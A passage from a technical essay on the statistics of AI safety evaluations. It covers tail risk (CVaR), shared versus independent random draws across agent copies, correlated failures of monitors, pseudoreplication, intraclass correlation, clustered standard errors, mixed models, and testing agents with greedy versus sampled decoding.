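A report should also say when the risk is computed. Luo and colleagues distinguish static risk, computed once on a run's total, from dynamic risk, computed at each step, working backwards from the last. With fresh draws, the worst 1% of outcomes at any one step is a harm, so the dynamic CVaR adds one harm per step and reaches 10, the same as with the shared draw. If the software instead made all ten choices in advance, and the calculation treated the whole list as known after the first step, the dynamic CVaR would be 1.44. The runs are identical either way, but the dynamic CVaR depends on when the analyst assumes the draws become known. Delage and colleagues warn of a similar problem for law-invariant measures when a decision-maker sees the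 result of the random draw before the outcome of the decision.

CVaR is also harder to estimate than a harm rate because it uses only the worst runs. A test with 300 runs estimates the CVaR at 1% from the worst three.

### Matching averages does not match the tail

Santara and colleagues compared agents trained with GAIL to the experts they imitated. GAIL is an imitation-learning method that trains an agent until a second network cannot reliably distinguish its state-action pairs from the expert's. In most of five simulated movement tasks, the agents had much higher CVaR than the experts. Histograms of 250 runs each for two of the tasks, a hopping robot and a humanoid, showed more very high-cost runs for the agents.

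This experiment is weaker evidence about arrangement than it looks. The experts and the agents were both memoryless, and a memoryless policy's occupancy measure determines its action probabilities in every state it visits. An agent that matched the expert's occupancy measure exactly would therefore have behaved identically and had the same tail. The experiment shows that an approximate match can leave a large gap in the tail, which Santara and colleagues reduced by adding CVaR to the training objective.

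*Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) expresses CVaR as the expected loss after a reweighting of the runs, in which no run's probability may grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha$ = 1% the limit is 100. With the shared draw, this can raise the probability of a harmful run from 1% to 100%, so the expected loss becomes 10. With fresh draws, most of the extra weight has to go to runs with a single harm, so the expected loss is smaller. Because the reweighting acts on whole runs, two policies with the same occupancy measure can have quite different occupancy measures afterward.

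Even the expected number of harms can depend on how the randomness is arranged if a draw affects how long the run lasts. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies environments with unknown transition probabilities, which it calls static if they are drawn once for the whole run and resampled if they are drawn again at each step. In its example, a process earns 1 point per step until it ends, and its probability of continuing, $X$, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected total for a known, fixed $X$ is $1/(1-0.9X)$. If $X$ is static, averaging this over $X$ gives 2.56 points. If $X$ is resampled, only its average of 0.5 matters, and the expected total is $1/(1-0.45)$ = 1.82.

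If each point were a harmful action, the static version would cause about 40% more harm on average, because a high value of $X$ persists and keeps the process going. The randomness here is in the environment, but the calculation is the same for an agent whose tendency to continue varies. This effect is absent from the ten-step example only because harmful steps there don't change what comes next.

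Benyamine and colleagues average over runs for each draw, then apply a risk measure across the draws. This gives the risk from an unlucky draw, whereas the CVaR in the ten-step example gives the risk from an unlucky run. The average deletion rate among the worst 2% of agents is 100% for the fifty disk agents and 2% for the single agent. An evaluator has to decide which of these risks the customer faces.

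### Combining separate results

Harm rates from two parts of a system combine by simple averaging, as with the main model and its fallback. CVaR doesn't. Delage and colleagues give an example with $\alpha$ = 50%. One option always loses 1. The other loses 0 with probability 75% and 2 with probability 25%, so the worst half of its outcomes also averages 1. Now choose between them with a fair coin. The combined option loses 2 with probability 12.5%, 1 with probability 50% and 0 otherwise, and the worst half averages

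$$\frac{0.125 \times 2 + 0.375 \times 1}{0.5} = 1.25$$

The combined risk is higher than the risk of either part because the worst half can include more cases from whichever option did badly. An evaluator who measured the CVaR of each model behind a router and averaged the results could therefore understate the CVaR of the service.

Delage and colleagues prove that a random choice between options can never bring CVaR below that of the best option. The same holds for expected loss and value at risk, but not for every measure. In another of their examples, a manager choosing among five projects judges them by average profit minus a penalty for falling below that average. The best single project has a risk score of −0.53, where lower is better. A coin flip between two projects that score −0.52 and −0.15 scores −0.57. A developer whose system is judged by such a measure could improve its score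 by adding a random draw at the start, without making any component safer.

### Two prompts and the share of unsafe policies

A model answers each of two prompts harmfully 10% of the time, and each run contains only one of the prompts. One can describe the model as a mixture over deterministic policies, each with a fixed answer to both. The share of these policies that are unsafe on at least one prompt depends on how the harmful answers pair up:

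| Arrangement | Harmful on both | Harmful on one | Harmful on neither | Unsafe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Independent | 1% | 18% | 81% | 19% |
| Never together | 0% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

All three arrangements produce the same runs with the same probabilities. If a new policy is drawn for each run, a test with a million runs of each prompt would give a harmful answer rate of 10% for both prompts, but the share of unsafe policies could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. This range widens with more prompts. With ten prompts, each answered harmfully 10% of the time, the share can be anything from 10% to 100%. If the answers are independent, it is 65%.

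If a model draws new tokens for every request, "the share of unsafe policies" depends on how the evaluator chooses to describe the randomness, so there is no reason to report it. The share becomes meaningful when a draw persists, for example when a provider assigns each customer one of several fine-tuned versions or sets a fixed seed for each deployed copy. If the company then promises that at least 85% of customers will never get a harmful answer to either prompt, the promise holds when the same copies give both harmful answers and fails in the other two cases. To find out which case applies, testers have to give both prompts to the same copy and repeat this with many copies.

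A single conversation can also contain both prompts. The three arrangements then produce different runs, and 10%, 19% and 20% are ordinary harm rates. Whether the results reflect the pairing therefore depends on what counts as a run.

The same issue arises in training. In constrained reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for a policy that earns high reward while keeping an expected cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the known guarantees for a leading family of these algorithms allow a violation in one round to be offset by extra caution in another. Such a guarantee covers the mixture of all the policies from training, but not each policy individually. Suppose the limit is a 1% harm rate, and half of the policies have a rate of 0% and half a rate of 2%. The mixture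 meets the limit exactly, but if a company draws one policy from it at random and ships that policy to everyone, there is a 50% chance that every site will permanently exceed the limit.

Müller and colleagues prove a guarantee without such cancellation for their own algorithm. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note that companies deploy a single policy, so they develop guarantees for the last policy that training produces. On a synthetic problem, their method settled down, while a version without its stabilising term fluctuated more widely. This matters to an evaluator because a paper's "safe policy" may be an average over many policies, of which only one is deployed.

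### One draw for a thousand copies

A company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each handles one request. Each copy has a 1% chance of causing harm. If all copies share one random draw, either every copy causes harm or none does. If each copy makes its own draw, at least one will almost certainly cause harm, but the number that do will usually be near 10.

| Measure | Shared draw | Separate draws |
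|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of one copy | 1% | 1% |
| Expected harms | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of any harm | 1% | 99.996% |
| Chance that all 1,000 copies cause harm | 1% | Practically zero |
| CVaR, worst 1% of cases | 1,000 | About 19 |

Single-copy tests can't distinguish the two columns. If the harm is a wrong refund that staff can reverse, ten a day may be a routine cost, while 1,000 at once could be more than they can handle. If a single instance would be catastrophic, such as usable instructions for a biological weapon, the chance of any harm matters most, and separate draws look much worse. That comparison holds for one round of requests, but if the shared draw is repeated every day, the chance of at least one harmful day in a year is about 97%.

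Sharing a draw has the opposite effect when copies check each other. Suppose three monitors each miss a harmful action 10% of the time, and the action gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens 0.1% of the time. If they always miss together, it happens 10% of the time, the same as with one monitor.

Testers can easily miss that runs share a random draw. Suppose they run 300 copies under the same draw and see no harm. If the runs were independent, a harm rate of 1% would produce a clean result only 4.9% of the time. With the shared draw, the same harm rate would produce one 99% of the time. Even if half of all possible draws were harmful, the test would come out clean half of the time. At 95% confidence, 300 clean independent runs rule out harm rates above 1%, but 300 clean runs under one shared draw rule out only rates above 95%.

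Here the number of harms is always 0 after one result of the draw and always 1,000 after the other, so more runs under the same draw cannot reveal the uncertainty in that number. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) makes the general point that a loss can be constant under each of two probability models and still be random under a mixture of them.

The remedy is to repeat the draw itself. If the total stays at 300 runs, testers can divide them in different ways:

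| Number of draws | Runs per draw | Chance of seeing harm if each draw is shared | Chance if every run has its own draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 30 | 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 150 | 2 | 78% | 95% |
| 300 | 1 | 95% | 95% |

Using 300 draws with one run each is the best way to find the harm, but it can't show how the randomness is arranged, since no two runs share a draw. Two runs per draw are enough to show this, because harmful runs always come in pairs if the draw is shared, while with separate draws both runs are harmful in only one pair in 10,000.

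In practice, runs are rarely either fully independent or fully determined by a shared draw. If 3 of the 300 runs in a batch are harmful, the draw did not decide every run in the same way, but it might have set the harm rate to 1% for this batch and could set it to 50% for the next. Only further draws would show whether the rate varies like this. A new draw means a new seed if the copies share a seed, a new training run if they share weights and the claim is about the training method, or a new version of a web page if they all read the same one.

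### Evidence that copies fail together

In real services, a single cause can affect many users at once. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 high-severity incidents in systems that serve language models, and sorted them into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine and operations. Such incidents can disrupt thousands of customer requests, according to the paper. These incidents were service failures, not harmful actions by a model, so they don't show how often correlated harm occurs. But a wrong configuration that reaches every copy of a model could change how they all behave, just as it can take them offline.

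*DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for spreading model requests over many machines, warns that replicas in different places can still depend on one software update channel or one model registry. It recommends evaluating failures of isolated machines separately from failures of shared components. A safety test could separate them the same way, with one set of runs that varies only the token sampling and another that changes the software update, the system prompt or the retrieved documents for all copies at once.

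A classical result on fault tolerance is that a network of at least $3f+1$ nodes can tolerate $f$ faulty ones, so four nodes can tolerate one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that systems using several language models as checkers cannot safely assume that the models fail independently. Two checkers from the same model family can share a weakness to one prompt, so a single input can produce two faults. As a cautious design assumption, the paper treats the correlation between failures as potentially high whenever checkers share a model family, prompt template or document collection, unless calibration data support a lower figure.

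Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did measure shared failures, though between different models. They had 38 models answer each question in ten groups of benchmarks five times. For every pair of models, they compared each answer from one with each answer from the other, up to 25 comparisons per question, and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then subtracted the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model was wrong and how often the other models gave each wrong answer. On the resulting scale, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means the maximum.

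Shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs of models whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the least alike, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou measured similarity by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both models' responses to unrelated prompts, after correcting for the frequency of individual characters. After controlling for capability and meaning, difference in writing had a modest rank correlation of −0.22 with shared failure. The correlation was negative in all ten benchmark groups, but its 95% interval excluded zero in only four.

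The study did not compare any model with itself, so it gives no figure for copies of one model. Copies share all their weights and often their instructions, so their failures are probably more alike than those of any pair in the study. Drawing tokens separately for each copy removes only the part of the correlation that comes from a shared seed. If a document leads the model to cause harm 90% of the time, 1,000 copies that read it will cause about 900 harms, even if their tokens are drawn independently.

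## What counts as one independent observation?

If 1,000 copies of an agent read the same document in a test, the result can count as 1,000 observations for a claim about that document, but only as one for a claim about documents in general. The unit of analysis is what an evaluator counts as one observation when computing a rate and its uncertainty. The unit of randomisation is the level at which the system or the testers make a fresh random draw.

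Biologists face the same choice. To find out whether male mice have heavier brains than females, a researcher could weigh one brain of each sex five times, or five brains of each sex once each. Both plans produce ten measurements, but the first includes only one animal of each sex. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, call the extra weighings pseudoreplication and offer the rule "sample size is where you randomise". They checked 200 studies that treated parent animals and measured the offspring. Only 22% counted the right unit, 46% inflated their sample size, and 32% gave too little information to judge.

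Lazic and colleagues distinguish between what a claim is about, what researchers randomise and what they measure. For the disk agent, these could be all clean-up jobs, a single run and a single command. To find the right unit, an evaluator can imagine someone repeating the test to check the claim. Everything that person would sample anew adds uncertainty, and the highest level they would sample anew usually limits the number of independent observations.

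### From tokens to training runs

| Level | What is new in each observation | Claim that many observations support |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One draw from the model's probabilities | How likely a token is after one exact context |
| Step | One decision and its result | How likely a harmful action is at one point in a task |
| Run | One pass from the same starting point | The harm rate on this task |
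| Task | One scenario | The average harm rate on similar tasks |
| Task family | One kind of scenario | The average harm rate on new kinds of task |
| Deployed copy | One installation with its own seed, memory or settings | How harm rates vary between customers |
| Training run | One set of weights | The harm rates that a training method produces |

If an agent takes 50 steps in each of 100 runs, the 5,000 steps are not independent, because one bad decision early in a run can make many later steps harmful. An evaluator can still report the share of harmful steps, as long as they count each run as one observation when calculating the standard error.

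Runs on the same task are independent only if they don't affect each other. If the testers forget to restore the disk, or the agent saves notes that later runs can read, the first run changes the second. In such cases, Lazic and colleagues suggest moving the unit up one level, which here means counting the whole sequence of linked runs as one observation.

Tasks can also be related to each other. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so 100 tasks may come from only ten templates. If the claim covers new kinds of task, each template counts as one observation, giving a sample size of ten.

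Deployed copies that share a random draw count together as one observation of that draw. Similarly, one set of weights is one observation of a training method. Lazic and colleagues describe an analogous case in mice. Comparing one outbred strain with one inbred strain cannot show that outbred mice are smarter in general, however many mice are tested, because the two strains may differ for other reasons.

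### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Suppose testers run an agent ten times on each of 100 tasks and find harm in 20% of the 1,000 runs. How much the ten runs on a task add depends on how similar they are. Let $p_i$ be the harm rate on task $i$. The between-task variance $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ across tasks, and the within-task variance $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total that lies between tasks:

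$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

An ICC of 0 means that every task has the same harm rate. An ICC of 1 means that each task gives the same result every time. When each run is scored 0 or 1, the between-task and within-task variances add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall harm rate. If $p$ is 20%, the total is 0.16, so with an ICC of 0.5 each variance is 0.08.

This would happen if the agent caused harm in 60% of runs on a third of the tasks and never on the others. One harmful run would then show that the task belongs to the dangerous third, and the chance of harm in another run on that task would rise from 20% to 60%.

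The ICC is also the correlation between two runs on the same task. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of one score, the sum of $m$ runs on a task has variance $m\sigma^2$ from the individual runs plus $m(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}\,\sigma^2$ from the pairs. Averaging over $n$ independent tasks gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{observed rate}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}\bigr]$$

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the variance exceeds that of $nm$ independent runs. Here it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so for a claim about similar tasks, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 182 runs, each on a different task.

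### Three standard errors from the same data

The same 1,000 runs can produce three standard errors:

| Assumption or claim | Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 runs are independent | $\sqrt{0.16/1000}$ | 1.3 points | 17.5% to 22.5% |
| The claim is about similar tasks in general | $\sqrt{0.08/100 + 0.08/1000}$ | 3.0 points | 14.2% to 25.8% |
| The claim is about these 100 tasks only | $\sqrt{0.08/1000}$ | 0.9 points | 18.2% to 21.8% |

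The first figure is wrong for both claims, though it would be right for a test with one run on each of 1,000 separate tasks.

In the second row, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Another 100 tasks from the same source could easily include 28 or 38 dangerous ones instead of 33. This part of the uncertainty is 2.8 points, and more runs on the original tasks would not reduce it.

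In the third row, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty because the claim covers only these tasks. The result is even smaller than the first figure because each task gets exactly ten runs, so the dangerous tasks can't make up more than their share of the runs by chance.

If a company's limit is a harm rate of 25%, the choice of row can determine whether the agent passes. The agent is clearly below the limit on these 100 tasks, but the data do not rule out a rate above 25% on similar tasks.

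The gap widens if the tasks come from templates. Suppose there are ten templates with ten tasks each, and 0.06 of the 0.08 between-task variance lies between templates. For a claim about new templates, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06}{10} + \frac{0.02}{100} + \frac{0.08}{1000}} = 0.079$$

That is 7.9 points, from the same 1,000 runs and the same 20%.

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue against always clustering at the highest level. They simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 groups and repeatedly drew random samples of about 100,000 units, which included members of every group. Standard errors that treated each group as a cluster were much too large, while ordinary ones gave accurate intervals. Both calculations used the same data, so researchers could not tell from the data alone which was right. According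 to Abadie and colleagues, they also need to know how the sample was drawn and whether the population contains groups that the sample lacks. For an AI test, this means knowing whether the claim covers tasks that nobody ran.

### How large is the intraclass correlation in practice?

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the intraclass correlation (ICC) for agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require reasoning and tools, at three levels of difficulty. FRAMES requires finding and combining facts from several documents. The main experiments ran each question 64 times. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across GAIA's three levels and from 0.50 to 0.74 on a sample of 50 FRAMES questions, so 0.5 is a realistic value for an agent. These values are for correct answers, and the ICC for harmful behaviour could differ.

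On the easiest level of GAIA, GPT-4o with web search was correct in 22.7% of 3,392 runs over 53 questions. If all the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 21.3% to 24.1%. Mustahsan and colleagues report 14.0% to 31.4%, which accounts for variation between questions. With an ICC of 0.56, the design effect is about 36, so the 3,392 runs give about as much information as 93 runs on separate questions. The paper also gives the formula for independent runs as a way to compute confidence intervals, but using it here would produce the narrower interval.

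Medical researchers use the design effect for trials that randomise whole clinics instead of individual patients. The trial-review protocol *Glycaemic control for patients with severe acute brain injury* assumes an ICC of 0.1 when a trial does not report one. With ten runs per task, the design effect would then be 1.9. Evaluators who used this default would greatly overstate the precision of most of the agent tests above.

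Estimates of the ICC tend to be too high when there are few runs per task. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. One cause is that Mustahsan and colleagues estimate the between-question variance from the question averages, which also differ by chance. This adds $\sigma_w^2/m$ to the variance estimate, and evaluators can subtract it. In the worked case, the 100 task averages would have a variance of about 0.088, and subtracting 0.08/10 recovers the correct 0.08.

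Treating a high ICC as a sign of a reliable agent, as Mustahsan and colleagues do, can mislead in a safety test. An agent that causes harm in exactly 1% of runs on every task has an ICC of 0, while one that always causes harm on 1% of tasks and never on the rest has an ICC of 1. The second agent is more predictable, but both cause harm at the same average rate, and users on the affected tasks are much worse off with the second.

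An evaluation report also has to name the groups it used to calculate an ICC. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on four scientific tasks, with 432 configurations per task. The configurations differed in the information the agent received, its reasoning, its instructions to check its work, its time limit and the size of its model. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. The other 46% or so was between configurations, so it is not comparable to an ICC between tasks. The finding suggests adding configuration as a level in the table above, because a claim about an agent "as customers will set it up" needs tests under several set-ups.

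### Clustered standard errors

The design effect assumes the same number of runs on every task and needs an estimate of the ICC. Clustered standard errors need neither. Social scientists developed the method, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set it out for tests of language models. He supposes that the questions in a test are a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. If they come in related groups, or clusters, the independent draws are the clusters:

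$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c \Bigl(\sum_{i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Bigr)^2}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is score $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar{s}$ is the overall average and $N$ is the total number of scores. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring, whereas the ordinary standard error squares each deviation separately.

In the worked case, the average is 0.2, so a harmful run deviates by 0.8 and a safe run by −0.2. A task with ten harmful runs has a total deviation of 8, which adds 8² = 64 to the sum. Squaring each run's deviation separately would add only 6.4. On a task with two harmful runs and eight safe ones, the deviations cancel and add nothing, whereas squaring them separately would add 1.6. The more often runs on the same task agree, the larger the clustered standard error becomes.

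Miller applied this to three benchmarks using Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.51 ÷ 1.10 = 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

DROP has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, or about 16 per passage. Its clustered standard error is 3.05 times the naive one, which means a design effect of 9.3 and an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.5. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, and its adjustment for clustering is small.

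*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, attributes Miller's threefold ratio to repeated sampling of the same item, but in Miller's paper the ratio comes from different questions about the same passage. The formula covers both cases, but with repeated sampling the ratio depends on the number of runs per item and the ICC.

Miller recommends averaging the repeated answers to each question, then computing the standard error across those averages. He warns that pooling all the answers as if they were independent gives a wrong result. With equal numbers of runs per task, averaging by task and clustering by task give practically the same standard error, 3.0 points in the worked case. If the tasks are related, the evaluator should cluster by group of related tasks instead. Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters, so ten templates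 would be a weak basis for estimating a standard error.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives names to the two claims in the worked case. The report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. For harm rates in the worked case, the standard error is 0.9 points for the fixed set and 3.0 points for all similar questions.

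*New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, states that evaluators often don't specify which kind of accuracy they mean. A common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to the summary, this gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

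NIST lets evaluators choose whether to report generalised accuracy, but notes that it is reasonable for the broader statements they often want to make. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues that most evaluations have to account for both prediction noise, which comes from repeated answers to a question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Some safety tests are exceptions. If a developer has fixed a failure on 100 known prompts and wants to confirm the repair, those prompts are the whole population. But a claim that an agent is safe to release also covers tasks that testers haven't written.

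The report also demonstrates a third method, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model gives every AI system $j$ an ability $a_j$ and every question $i$ an easiness $b_i$, and combines them into the probability of a correct answer:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$$

The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. The model is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed and the questions as random draws from a larger population. Averaging the probability over that population gives the generalised accuracy. For a safety test, the probability would be that of harm instead of a correct answer.

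Keller and colleagues tried the approach on simulated data and on 22 language models, using the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary, well-specified mixed models gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions had particularly high estimated difficulty for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates, so an evaluator who wants equal numbers of easy and hard tasks can't rely on human labels.

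Mixed models also separate the variance between questions from the variance within them. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. Penguins had the higher ICC because the models were more consistent on each question and their scores varied more from one question to another.

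Splitting the variance this way would also be useful for harm rates. If most of it lies between tasks, as with Penguins, developers can look for what the dangerous tasks have in common and perhaps block them. If most of it lies within tasks, no small set of tasks explains the harm, and a clean run of a task is only weak evidence that the next run of that task will be clean.

### HiBayES and small agent tests

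Agent tests often have few runs because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases. The framework uses mixed models with several levels, such as repeats within tasks, tasks within subject areas and subject areas within broader domains. It is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a probability distribution (the prior) for each unknown quantity and updates it with the data.

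The main benefit for small samples is partial pooling, in which the estimate for each task borrows information from the others. Suppose that harm rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with a mean of 20% and an ICC of 0.5. If $h$ of $m$ runs on a task are harmful, the estimate for that task is

$$\frac{h + 0.2}{m + 1}$$

A single harmful run gives an estimate of 60% instead of 100%, and a single safe run gives 10% instead of 0%. With ten runs, the task's own data mostly determine the estimate, so ten harmful runs give 93% and ten safe runs give 2%.

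In one example, Luettgau and colleagues tested four models (o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview) on GAIA's 165 tasks. They aimed to repeat each task ten times per model, and ran o1 and o3-mini with different amounts of reasoning. This produced 11,650 observations. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time.

An ordinary binomial model assumes that runs under the same conditions share one success probability, and it fit the data poorly because so many tasks had extreme success rates. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success probability from a beta distribution for each combination of AI model, task and reasoning effort. It scored better than two binomial models on WAIC, which estimates how well a statistical model will predict new data. Under the beta-binomial model, more reasoning helped o3-mini at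 all three difficulty levels, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

The example supports using a beta-binomial model for agents that tend to succeed or fail consistently. It is weaker evidence that the framework works with very small samples, because the whole data set was large even though each task had few runs. The true rates are also unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against them.

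One of the framework's decision rules is risky for safety tests. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one agent causes harm in 200 of 1,000 independent runs, and another causes none in five. With a flat prior, the second agent's interval is 0% to 39%, which contains the first agent's interval of about 18% to 23%. The two agents would count as equivalent only because the second had so few runs.

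### What mixed models assume

The main objection to mixed models is that they narrow the intervals by adding assumptions, for example about the shape of the distribution of task difficulties. NIST acknowledges this, but replies that evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and that checking them can also reveal problems with the benchmark's design.

The worked case shows how far such a check can go. One analyst assumes the beta distribution above. Another assumes two kinds of task, a third with a harm rate of 60% and the rest with a rate of zero. Both assumptions give an overall rate of 20% and an ICC of 0.5:

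| With ten runs on each of 100 tasks | Beta distribution | Two kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for similar tasks | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Expected tasks with no harmful run | 54 | 67 |
| Expected tasks with ten harmful runs | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Estimated harm rate after ten harmful runs | 93% | 60% |

The standard error of the overall rate is the same in both columns, but the estimates for individual tasks differ. Counting how many tasks had no harmful runs and how many had ten would usually show which assumption fits better. With only one run per task, the data could not distinguish the two assumptions, because both predict 20 harmful results in 100.

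Bayesian models also require the analyst to choose a prior, which critics call subjective. Luettgau and colleagues answer that the analyst states the prior openly, so others can challenge it. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking what those priors imply before the data come in. This works best when the data can outweigh a poor prior.

A hierarchical model cannot estimate the variation at a level with hardly any observations. Luettgau and colleagues use their hierarchical framework, HiBayES, to estimate the overall performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average of all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall estimate midway between the two domains, which is sensible if each domain should count equally. As evidence about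 performance in other domains, however, the 8,025 answers amount to two observations, so the interval depends heavily on the prior for how much domains differ.

No check on the data can show that the tasks resemble the ones customers will give the agent. Lazic and colleagues warn that hierarchical models cannot correct for a test that repeated the wrong thing. If all 100 tasks come from one template, a Bayesian model can still produce an interval for new templates, but the interval's width will reflect the analyst's prior, not the 1,000 runs.

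## Should a policy be tested with its randomness on or off?

Temperature and the other decoder settings are part of a language model's policy, so changing them changes the policy being tested. An evaluator can therefore choose the right tasks and count observations correctly but still test the wrong policy. Evaluators can turn the randomness off, so that the policy always takes the most probable action at each step, use the settings that customers will use, or repeat the test across a range of settings.

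Testing without randomness first became common in reinforcement learning. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025) recount in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds* that early tests of Atari-playing agents included a small share of random actions, such as 5%, so that the agents wouldn't repeat the same cycle forever. Researchers later switched to always taking the agent's preferred action. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) evaluated several language models on seven common benchmarks and called the variation in their outputs a critical but overlooked issue.

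### Greedy decoding creates a different policy

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 70% and otherwise always gives the same harmful answer. Greedy decoding always selects the refusal, so a greedy test shows a harm rate of 0% however often the testers repeat it. If users get answers sampled at temperature 1, the harm rate is 30%.

The error can also go the other way. A second model has one harmful answer with probability 30% and seven differently worded refusals with probability 10% each. Its most probable answer is harmful, so a greedy test shows a harm rate of 100%, although the model refuses 70% of the time under sampling. If each answer is a single draw, the softmax formula gives these harm rates:

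| Temperature | Model with one refusal | Model with seven refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 56% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% |

A lower temperature makes the first model safer and the second more dangerous. An evaluator who knows only the greedy result can't tell whether the sampled harm rate is higher or lower, or by how much.

Real answers have many tokens, and greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, doesn't always produce the most probable answer. For example, a model might start with "Sorry" 60% of the time and then choose evenly among six endings. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "Sure" and always continues the same way. The most probable answer is the one that starts with "Sure", at 40%, but greedy decoding produces one of the "Sorry" answers, which have a probability of 10% each.

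The gap between sampled and greedy results can grow over a long task. An agent with a 1% chance of harm at each of ten steps causes harm in 9.6% of sampled runs, but never under greedy decoding if the safe action is always the most probable. Removing the randomness can also make an agent worse at its task, as in the absent-minded driver problem.

### Training with noise and deploying without it

Some developers remove the randomness before deployment, so a deterministic test matches what they ship. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) studies this practice for systems such as robot controllers. The developers add noise during training so that the agent tries different actions, then switch the noise off because stochastic controllers often fall short of standards for reliability, safety and traceability.

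The noise can enter in two ways. Action-based exploration adds fresh noise to every action, which is step-by-step randomisation. Parameter-based exploration changes the policy's parameters at random once, at the start of each run, which is a mixture over policies. Let $J_A(\theta)$ be the expected total reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$ and noisy actions, and $J_D(\theta)$ the expected total reward with the noise off. Montenegro and colleagues prove that

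$$|J_D(\theta) - J_A(\theta)| \le L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

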